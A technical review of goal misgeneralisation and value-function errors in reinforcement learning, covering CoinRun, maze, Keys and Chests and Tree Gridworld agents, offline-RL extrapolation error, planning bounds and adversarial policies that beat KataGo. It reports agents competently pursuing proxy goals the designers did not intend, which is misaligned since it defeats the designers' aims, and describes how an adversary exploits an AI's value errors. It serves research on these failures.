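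Shah and colleagues tracked the agent's behaviour using a measure called affinity, which is about 0 for an agent that moves at random and about 1 for one that heads for trees as fast as possible. At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so most grids stayed full. Its reward rose as its chopping improved. Soon it was felling trees even when only one to three remained, and most grids lost all their trees, which led to a long period of almost no reward. The agent then learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end it mostly ignored trees when there were six or fewer and began chopping at seven, which kept most grids at six to nine trees. Shah and colleagues plot one randomly chosen run and report the same pattern with other seeds.

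The agent first learned that chopping faster brings more reward. This was correct while the agent was clumsy, because new trees grew faster than it could fell them. It became wrong once the agent was skilled enough to fell trees faster than they grew back. Shah and colleagues classify the agent at its first peak of reward as a case of goal misgeneralisation, because its experience until then fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". They measured the agent's behaviour, not its value estimates, so the experiment doesn't show that an error in those estimates was the cause.

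Continued learning can correct an estimate only while the environment still supplies the experience needed to correct it. In Tree Gridworld, the agent corrected itself after the collapse, but this depended on trees growing back. On bare ground, every action earns nothing, so the agent gets little information about what it should have done differently. An empty grid produces a tree about once in a million steps. Across 256 empty grids, one appears about every 3,900 steps, so running many copies gave the agent far more chances to learn than a single forest would have. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

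The Monster Gridworld experiment shows that an agent can cause such a change in its environment without learning anything new. The agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields, which destroy monsters that would otherwise take away points. Some agents were trained only on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

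### Learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps without trying actions itself. The environment stays the same, but as its policy improves, the agent comes to favour actions that the recordings don't contain. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values that networks assign to such actions.

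The corridor shows how one of these values can spread. Suppose the recordings contain only steps to the right, and the network happens to value a step left from cell 2 at 12 instead of the correct 7.29. The Q-learning target for stepping right from cell 1 uses the highest estimate in cell 2, so it becomes 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 instead of 8.1. The target for stepping right from cell 0 then becomes 9.72 instead of 7.29. Because the recordings contain no step left from cell 2, training doesn't correct the 12 directly. An agent that could act would go left from cell 2, reach cell 1, and compare the 12 with a target of 0.9 × 10.8 = 9.72. Repeated visits would lower the estimate until going right looked better again.

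Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using an actor-critic method called DDPG. In one experiment, the offline agent learned from a million steps recorded while another agent trained with a lot of random variation in its actions. In another, it learned from an expert's recordings. In the most telling experiment, two agents trained at the same time on identical data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. In every experiment, including every trial with identical data, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered its data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. Even with expert data, it soon stopped choosing the expert's actions and chose others whose value its critic overestimated.

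They give other causes besides absent data. In an environment that involves chance, a limited sample can misrepresent how often each outcome follows an action. Training also gives most weight to actions that are common in the data, which may not be the ones the new policy prefers. As a remedy, they restricted the agent to actions resembling those in the data. They proved that, in an environment without chance, the data determine a policy's value exactly for every possible reward function only if the policy never leaves the recorded states and actions. In all their tests, the restricted agent did at least as well as the one that produced the data.

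Every serious offline method now tries to deal with this problem, but it remains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still explains how maximising over unrecorded actions introduces errors into other estimates, and *SMAC* (2026) calls value errors the main problem for offline methods. It says that most methods keep the policy close to the data, exclude unrecorded actions from the learning target or deliberately lower the estimates for those actions.

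In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found that how a method turns its value estimate into a policy often mattered more than how it learned the estimate. Existing methods were often close to optimal in states like those in the data, but performed worse when the policy met new states in use. Failures in unfamiliar states are closer to what happens when an environment changes than errors about unfamiliar actions in familiar states.

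Errors that build up over many steps are another limit. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested standard offline methods on billion-scale datasets, and they still improved little on long, complex tasks. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that a low training error can be misleading because a state's value error is the discounted sum of the Bellman residuals along the rest of the path. Suppose the coin is a hundred steps away, the discount factor is 0.99, and each estimate is 0.1 higher than the next state's estimate implies. The errors add up to 6.3 at the start, where the correct value is 3.7. Using several recorded rewards before relying on an estimate shortens the chain, and this helped considerably in the 2025 experiments. But the recorded actions may be poor ones, and *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening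 the horizon can make it impossible to identify the best policy.

An offline agent often performs worse at first when it resumes learning in the real environment, even though the new experience should correct its extrapolation errors. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) identifies overvalued unseen states as a likely cause. After 10,000 updates, one widely used method had moved towards actions that its initial critic rated highly. More cautious estimates prevented the drop but often prevented learning too. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes such failures to value estimates that diverge once the agent moves from recorded to new experience. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup (2026) found another cause in agents that no longer have the old data. If such an agent keeps training its model of normal behaviour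 on its own narrow recent experience, it quickly loses the variety it learned offline and does too little useful exploration to correct its critic. Freezing that model while the value estimate continued to learn substantially improved results across seven groups of tasks.

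## What have experiments on trained agents found?

Most of the experimental evidence that trained networks acquire proxy goals comes from small video games. Koch, Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which they later expanded with direct tests of the critic and renamed *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method, and their only input was an image of the game. The games came from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels at random so that agents have to learn general skills instead of memorising moves. A training run normally used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps.

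### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the game mentioned earlier, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. For the test, Koch and colleagues generated new levels and put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the hazards on its way to the end of the level, and generally got the coin only by accident. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compared this with a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's images.

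Nothing in training showed that the reward came from the coin rather than from reaching the end of the level. This may make the test seem unfair, but Koch and colleagues reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard.

The team trained further agents with the coin placed at random 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time, then tested them all with the coin always placed at random. The more often the coin's position was randomized in training, the less often the agent ran past it to the end. jbkjr (Jack Koch) and Langosco (2021) plot the rates in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post on the results. A commenter there noted that randomizing 2% of levels (roughly 2,000 of 100,000) was enough to cut this failure to about a third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues base their remedy on finding such levels and making sure that training covers them.

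The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as random placement increased. He guessed that a few displaced coins might teach an agent that going right isn't enough without giving it the skill to do anything better. If so, goal misgeneralisation fell partly because some agents had become less competent, not because they fetched the coin.

### The cheese maze

In the team's first maze experiment, the agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent still went to the corner. Koch and colleagues suggest that agents learn this policy and the one in CoinRun because both are simple to express as actions, such as "keep moving right". The commenter objected that finding the corner of a maze is much more complicated than moving right, so it may be only slightly simpler than finding the cheese.

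Later work found that "go to the corner" poorly described one of the team's maze networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block at the top right. In about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, the network reached the cheese about 71% of the time. The researchers used three distances, including the cheese's distance from the corner and from the split, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Even after allowing for the number of steps, they found that the agent was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line.

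They also examined a layer halfway through the network, which represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers called channels. By eye, they found eleven channels whose high values marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the split 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. The network apparently had the information it needed to find the cheese, so the agent didn't go to the corner simply because it failed to detect the cheese.

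A reward of "10 for reaching the corner" would therefore mispredict most of this agent's runs. A better description would make the goal depend on how close the cheese is, but each added condition makes the implied reward longer and less informative. Mini and colleagues studied the actor, so their results don't show what the critic had learned.

### The colour and shape maze

Koch and colleagues built a second maze in which the agent couldn't use position as a proxy. They trained the agent to reach a yellow line placed at random, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). They interpret this as generalising by colour instead of shape.

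Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the game screen to the 64 × 64 pixels that the agent receives made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. In some of the 89%, the agent may therefore have been unable to see the red line. They rebuilt the maze with pure colours and a small fixed size, which cut training time from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

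Most of the first 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed, still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. This is because the network receives the image as separate grids for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. An agent that relies on green can't detect a red line against a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem, the only object it can detect. The apparent preference for yellow therefore depends partly on which colour channel an agent happened to learn to use. On black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green one and the rest preferred green. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line.

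This resembles the corridor agent, whose starting weights determined which way it walked when two signals were equally strong. Researchers who test only a few seeds can also miss unusual outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line.

Shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object in a maze, then retrained copies of them on a second object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair. The choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to fit a score for each object, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about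 90% of the remaining pairs. Training hadn't required this consistency, because agents never had to choose between two rewarding objects during training.

The agents' training histories also affected their preferences. After retraining on a second object, agents were still attracted to features of the first, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, its influence grew, and the second object's other feature gained much less influence than it otherwise would have. Training on the same two objects in the opposite order could therefore produce different preferences. This supports the idea that a proxy learned early can persist because later training puts little pressure on the agent to replace it. Brown and Young predicted many of the preferences from the training history using a model with only a few variables, but they measured the agents' choices, not their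 value estimates.

### Keys and Chests

In CoinRun and the mazes, the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training. In Keys and Chests, the proxy is instead a useful step towards the reward. The agent collects keys in a maze. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest gives a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

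In the test, the agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it noticed the collected keys displayed in the top right corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The commenter under the forum post proposed "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which also fits much of the behaviour.

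This fits the earlier account of how value can spread back from a chest to the keys that open it. Koch and colleagues also suggest that keys gave the agent more frequent feedback than chests. But they examined the critic only in CoinRun, so it remains untested whether value estimates explain the agent's behavior with keys and chests.

The error can also do very little harm by the designers' own measure. With the team's discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 100 steps to collect spare keys reduces the value of the last chest by only about 10%. Training would therefore do little to discourage such a detour, even if the agent sometimes met levels with spare keys.

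### What the critic had learned in CoinRun

Koch and colleagues tested how much the critic's estimate depended on the coin and how much on the end of the level. They compared its output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

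The high estimate at an end without a coin is stronger evidence of an error than the low estimate for a coin in the middle of a level. PPO's critic estimates the value of the agent's current policy, not the optimal value. If the agent usually runs past a coin in the middle, the coin adds little to what that policy will earn, so a low estimate may be nearly right. But an end without a coin gives no reward under any policy, so a high estimate there is wrong. This error corresponds to the +10 estimate for entering the empty cell 4 after someone moves the corridor's coin.

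The team then made the wall at the end of the level passable. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. Koch and colleagues argue that an actor consistent with this critic should stay at the wall, or return to it after passing through. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The team concludes that the critic had learned to favour the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

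Passing through the wall is consistent with the critic's value estimates. Cell 3 has the highest value in the corridor because the reward comes on the next step, so an agent there should leave the cell. The agent's behavior conflicts with the estimates if it finds no reward past the wall and still doesn't turn back.

Suppose the corridor now continues past cell 4 and contains no coin. The critic gives 8.1, 9 and 10 for cells 1, 2 and 3, as in training, and 5 for every cell further on. If an agent used these estimates to look one step ahead, a step right from cell 3 would score 4.5 and a step left would score 8.1, so the agent would end up moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3. An actor that learned to step right in every cell would instead keep going right.

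The same successful training could produce both, because the two networks have different tasks. The critic has to predict how much reward is coming and how soon, and the end wall is an excellent sign of that. The actor only has to make good actions more likely. In a game where the agent nearly always needs to go right, the actor can do this without learning that the wall predicts reward.

### What follows for actor-critic agents

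The critic's value estimates suggest that the agent's goal is to reach the wall, but the actor's behaviour fits "move right" better, so inferring the goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer. The two goals looked identical until the researchers changed the wall.

Koch and colleagues also point out that such differences could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true value function. Their experiment doesn't demonstrate this, since the critic was wrong too, but the corridor example shows that it is possible. Even if a critic gives the correct value wherever the coin lies, its estimates will only train the actor to step right if the coin stays in cell 4 throughout training. An actor that learns to step right in every cell will walk away from a coin in cell 0, although the critic's estimate is still correct.

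The trained CoinRun actor chooses its moves without the critic, so the critic's high value estimate at the empty wall didn't cause the agent to go there. CoinRun shows that a learned value function can favour a proxy and that an agent can competently pursue one, but not that the first caused the second. Testing that would require an agent that chooses actions by their estimated value, or an experiment that changes the critic during training and observes the effect on the actor.

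In these agents, a large shared network processed the image and passed the same features to a small actor network and a small critic network, which still diverged. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) studied actors and critics that shared nothing. They trained agents with PPO and two related methods on Procgen's 16 games and measured what information each network extracted from the image. With PPO, the separate critic held 35% more information than a shared network about which training level the agent was in, while the separate actor held 20% less. The separate actor's internal states were also better than the shared network's for identifying which action the agent had just taken, and the separate critic's were much worse.

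Their example of an assembly line shows why. An agent accepts or rejects parts one at a time, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The agent can act well knowing only whether the current part is good, but to predict its future reward it needs to know how many parts are left, which depends on the level. A network that kept only what it needed to predict value perfectly couldn't choose the right action for each part, so its best policy would be to reject everything.

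Garcin and colleagues also found that the critic affected which experience the agent collected. When they gave the critic an additional training task, the actor usually collected more data relevant to that task. A critic can therefore influence an actor's goal by affecting which situations the actor learns from, as well as by scoring its actions. They measured information and not the agents' goals after the environment changed, so their results help explain why the two networks might learn different proxies but don't show which ones they learn.

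### Attribution maps

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Koch and colleagues made such maps for the CoinRun critic by calculating how much its value estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They used only the size of each pixel's effect because the sign was hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. They concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but the coin might still matter somewhat.

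An earlier article, *Understanding RL Vision* (Jacob Hilton and colleagues, 2020), had seemed to show that the coin did matter. It studied a different CoinRun agent, in ordinary levels. It traced the agent's value estimate back to a middle layer of the network and grouped that layer's activity into a few features, most of which matched objects in the game. One feature detected coins. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background once activated it, the estimated chance of finishing the level jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step.

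Hilton and colleagues tested their interpretation of the network's features by editing the network. After they disabled the buzzsaw feature, buzzsaws ended 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. The original agent did worse than the edited one when buzzsaws were invisible, failing about 32% of levels, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. They made similar edits for enemies, but no comparable edit to test whether the agent used the coin.

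jbkjr and Langosco ran the published agent in their modified levels, and it ignored the moved coin just as their own agents did. A coin that raised the value estimate in training was therefore no guarantee that the agent would pursue coins. When they applied the article's tools to the modified levels, the coin generally no longer received positive value. The features were less clear. Several now included coins, but together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the team called the result somewhat inconclusive. In one complete run, the estimate reacted far more strongly to the approaching end wall than to the coin.

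Hilton replied under the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the analysis of its network:

- The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels used the Procgen version. Procgen leaves out two grey squares that show the agent's speed, so more had changed than the position of the coin.
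- The team used the modified levels both to select the features and to measure their effect on value. The original coin feature might still have had an effect, but one too weak for the method to select it.
- If the effect of the coin had really fallen, the cause could be that the network detected the coin less well, or that the detection had less influence on the value estimate.
- The example images for each feature are the most extreme ones, so coins could appear in most of them even if the feature gave coins little weight.

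The team did not answer in the thread, but the later experiments avoid most of these problems. Comparing the critic's output on images with and without a coin requires no choice of features, and the experiment with the passable wall tests behaviour directly. The image comparison still can't show why the coin had no effect. An average change in the critic's output close to zero could also result from rises in some situations and falls in others.

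Researchers have similar doubts about attribution maps in general. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed explanations of game-playing agents based on these maps and found that many couldn't be proved wrong. They recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses, then changing the game to test them. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite that review as finding that researchers had tested only 7% of such claims experimentally. Their method adds up the attribution for each object over many images, tracks the totals through training, and compares them with the agent's behaviour and with other kinds of map. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) describes the basic problem as unsolved because nobody knows a deep network's true reasons, so maps can't be checked against them.

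Maps of learned rewards have the same weakness. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found that existing methods often highlighted irrelevant changes in the output. One possible reason is that shaping can change large parts of a reward function without affecting which policy is best.

### Beyond one agent in one game

The 950 images and 114 wall crossings show that the trained agent behaved reliably, but estimating how often training would produce the same split between actor and critic would require a large sample of trained agents. The maze experiments with many seeds suggest that the split could vary between training runs.

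The games are also simple, and the researchers chose them because it was easy to build in a proxy. Koch and colleagues present their results as demonstrations that the failure exists, and simple games suit that purpose because it is easy to see what the agent is doing. (They also test a formal way to separate goal-directed runs from aimless ones.) The results don't show how common the failure is in larger systems, where proxies may be weaker and training more varied.

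Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure an agent's value estimates after its environment changes. Most record what the agent does or how well it scores. For example, Wibowo and colleagues altered a small grid world in controlled ways, such as making the obstacles move, and tracked the agents' success rates.

*WCM* (2026) plots a robot critic's value estimates at 1,000 random positions within the robot's reach after a change of scene. The original critic distinguished less well between positions than before, and its estimates at a few points were far too high or too low. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) measures the error of critics for language models on data increasingly unlike their training data. On familiar data, its generative critic was only modestly more accurate than a conventional critic, but on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the generative critic's mean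 squared error was less than half the conventional critic's.

Both studies confirm that critics can become less accurate in new settings, but neither tests whether the errors favour a proxy. The robot critic's scattered extreme estimates seem more likely to cause erratic behaviour than a consistent new goal. The CoinRun comparison of coin and wall is unusual because it measured what a critic's errors favoured and then checked whether the actor favoured the same thing.

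## Does planning ahead correct a wrong value estimate?

Unlike the CoinRun actor, a planning agent uses a value estimate to choose its moves, but it applies the estimate only where its simulation stops. Before that, it adds up actual rewards, which can outweigh errors in the estimate. However, planning can also lead an agent to the states where its estimate is most wrong.

### The bound for longer lookahead

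Suppose an agent has an accurate model and simulates every possible sequence of $h$ steps. It takes the first step of the highest-scoring sequence, then plans again. As before, $\hat V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ at every state.

Simulating $h$ steps has the same effect as improving the estimate $h-1$ times and then looking one step ahead. To find the best line, the agent works back from the ends of the simulated lines, and each level amounts to a sweep of value iteration. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so after $h-1$ sweeps the error is at most $\gamma^{h-1}\varepsilon$. Putting this in place of $\varepsilon$ in the one-step bound, $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, gives

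$$L \le \frac{2\gamma \cdot \gamma^{h-1}\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2\gamma^h\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound takes these values:

| Steps of lookahead | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 198 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 181 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 121 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 73 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, halving the bound takes about 69 more steps of planning. Even with only two actions available at each step, there are about $10^{30}$ sequences of 100 actions, so no program can check them all.

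*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) and *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) give bounds that divide by $1-\gamma^h$ instead of $1-\gamma$. With an exact model and a perfect search, this lowers the figure for a hundred steps from 73 to about 1.15. The smaller figure holds for an agent that carries out all $h$ steps of a plan before planning again, because the value estimate then affects its choices only once every $h$ steps.

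An agent that replans after every step can do worse, because it may never finish any of its plans. Suppose its best plan is always to take one step that loses reward, then follow a path that loses none to an overestimated state exactly $h$ steps away. After the first step, that state is only $h-1$ steps away, so the search now ends one step past it, at a state with a low estimate. Taking another step that loses reward now seems to lead to a different overestimated state, so the agent does that instead. Each such step can lose as much as $2\gamma^h\varepsilon$, and if this repeats forever, the loss reaches the larger bound.

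### The moved coin with one and two steps of lookahead

In the corridor with the coin moved to cell 0, a greedy agent with the old action values walked to the empty cell 4. Suppose we give the agent a planner that uses the true rewards, but keep the state values from training, which are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 for cells 0 to 3. As before, entering cell 4 ends the episode but taking the coin doesn't.

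With one step of lookahead, the agent in cell 2 scores a step to the right at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and a step to the left at 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so it goes right. In cell 3, a step to the right scores 0 because the planner's model correctly shows cell 4 as empty. A step to the left scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent goes back to cell 2. It moves between the two cells forever and never gets the coin.

With two steps, the agent in cell 2 compares four lines:

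| Line | Score |
|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 7.29 = 14.90 |
| Left, right | 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 |
| Right, left | 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 |
| Right, right | 0 |

The agent goes left and fetches the coin. The same learned values have now produced three behaviours: walking to the far end, moving back and forth beside it, and fetching the coin. To predict which goal the agent will appear to have, we need to know both its value estimates and how it uses them.

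The winning score is still 5.90 too high. The correct value of cell 2 is 9, and the excess comes from the estimate for cell 0, which still includes reward from a coin at the far end. After taking the coin, the agent heads right again and then moves about near the end without entering cell 4. This doesn't reduce its total reward here, because there is none left to collect.

Two steps were enough only because the coin was two steps away. In a longer corridor, the agent would hover near the far end unless its simulation was long enough to reach the coin. The general bound is much looser. Once the coin is gone, every cell is worth 0 but cell 3 still has an estimate of 10, so $\varepsilon$ is 10. The bound then doesn't rule out losing the full 9 available from cell 2 unless the agent looks at least 30 steps ahead.

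The planner's model must also have the coin in its new position. If the model still has the coin in cell 4, the sequence "right, right" scores 9 and the agent walks to the empty end, as the greedy agent did.

### What a planner pursues beyond its simulation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an agent of this kind is trying to optimise its learned value function, not the reward function. His example is AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It explores continuations of the game and evaluates them with a learned value function. The search uses the actual result only when a simulated line reaches the end of the game, which is rare until the game is nearly over.

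Byrnes expects the same of more advanced planning systems. Such a system might consider inventing a new kind of microscope. He can't see how anyone would write a reward function that could score such an abstract idea, but a learned value function easily could. He says that whether training eventually makes the value function match the reward depends on the algorithm and the environment. An agent won't reliably reach that match if its environment keeps changing, if it has too many possible actions to try, or if some actions are irreversible.

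How well his description fits depends on how much of the score comes from the estimate. If a task pays a reward of 1 at every step forever and the estimate is exact, the estimate makes up a share $\gamma^h$ of the total, where $\gamma$ is the discount and $h$ is the number of steps of lookahead. At a discount of 0.99, that is 90% with ten steps and 37% with a hundred. In Go, the only reward is the result, so the whole score comes from the estimate unless a line of play reaches the end of the game. In the corridor, the two-step planner pursued the true reward once it could see the coin, then went back to pursuing its old estimate as soon as the coin was gone.

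### How search finds overestimated states

A search that compares more states is more likely to find one whose estimate is much too high. The corridor table with 12.29 in cell 0 (and the coin back in cell 4) is a small example. With one step of lookahead, an agent in cell 2 never considers cell 0 and goes straight to the coin. With two steps, "left, left" scores 0.81 × 12.29 = 9.95, while going right to the coin scores 9, so the agent turns left and never gets the coin. With three steps, the discounted estimate falls to 8.96, so the agent goes right to the coin again.

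In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) took trained Atari agents that used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and added a search over every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth. The search used an exact simulator, so its predictions of what would happen next were correct. Scores still fell in many games, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was largest with one step of lookahead.

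In one frame of Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, the best move was left, and the agent's action values favoured it. The one-step search instead compared the value estimates for the next states, and it chose right because the state after moving left had the lowest estimate. That low estimate was reasonable, because the agent was about to lose the game. The other moves were no better, but the agent had rarely visited the states they led to in training, and the estimates for those states had stayed closer to a typical, higher value.

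The one-step search usually chose a different action from the original agent. Their choices matched in 18% of states in Breakout and about 2% in Frostbite, another of the games. The Bellman error for the alternative actions was about 1.5 times as large as for the original agent's chosen actions in Breakout, and about twice as large in Frostbite.

Hallak and colleagues attribute this to the bias that comes from choosing the highest estimate. In their analysis, estimates are right on average but vary more after unfamiliar actions than after familiar ones. The highest estimate among unfamiliar action sequences therefore tends to be further above its true value. Frostbite has 18 actions, so a four-step search compares 104,976 sequences. If their errors were independent and standard normal, the largest would average about 4.4, compared with 1.54 for ten actions. Discounting reduces this bias,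 and in a deep enough search the reduction outweighs the effect of comparing more sequences.

Their correction subtracts a penalty from sequences that start with an action the original agent wouldn't have taken. They calculate the penalty from the Bellman errors at the first step of the search and scale it by a tuned factor. With the penalty, scores rose as the search went deeper in every game they tested. At four steps, scores were often more than double the original agent's, although in Asteroids search without the penalty did just as well.

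These experiments changed how the agents chose actions but not the games themselves. If the environment had changed too, the best action might have been an unfamiliar one. For example, in the corridor with the moved coin, the agent usually moves right from cell 2, and a penalty of more than 7.61 for moving left would stop the two-step planner from fetching the coin.

### When the model is also learned

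Most agents outside games and simulators have to learn their model of the environment, and the model can be wrong as well. The bound from *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* includes a term for this. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward for one step. If values can be as high as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the model's part of the bound simplifies to

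$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_m R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Looking further ahead reduces the part of the bound that comes from the value estimate, but the part that comes from the model's error, $\varepsilon_m$, doesn't depend on the number of steps. With a discount of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a model that predicts the wrong next state once in a thousand steps, the model's part is 19.8. A change in the environment could make $\varepsilon_m$ much larger.

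*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the models learned by MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. MuZero plans with a learned model instead of the rules of a game, and that model predicts only the rewards, values and likely actions needed for planning. The tests used 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. The models predicted the rewards of the agents' own behaviour almost exactly for a few steps ahead, but the errors grew with every further step. The errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take.

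MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its policy network assigns high probability. To test the model without this guidance, He and colleagues had the search treat all actions alike. They also replaced the value estimates at the end of each simulated sequence of actions with random play inside the model, so that errors in the value network couldn't affect the result. The unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with an exact model.

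When the policy network guided the search again, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The guidance helped partly because it kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. The model's lower accuracy on unfamiliar actions limits how much planning can correct. For example, models from early in training often gave wrong value estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later, and a search can't find a better policy if the model gives it a low score.

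The environments stayed the same throughout. If one changed, the model could be wrong about familiar actions too, and the policy network would keep steering the search towards those actions.

### Go programs and adversarial opponents

Go programs have an exact model of the game because the rules never change, but a new opponent can still take them into positions that were rare in training. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones.

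Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, but only when KataGo searched little or not at all. The researchers blocked this strategy with a simple rule and trained again, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

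The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary is otherwise weak and loses to human amateurs. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (roughly, the number of lines its search explores), it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than the best humans.

For most of a typical game, KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project site, notes that KataGo can keep predicting a win for many moves after its position has become hopeless. This looks like a mistake about how to win rather than the pursuit of some other outcome, though value errors don't always fit clearly into one category.

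With more search, KataGo lost less often but still lost most games. The adversary won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo's search uses the same network to suggest moves and to evaluate the positions at the end of each line. If the network evaluates the ring incorrectly in all of those positions, comparing more of them won't reveal the danger until some lines reach the capture.

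Wang and colleagues' Go expert learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 search visits per move.

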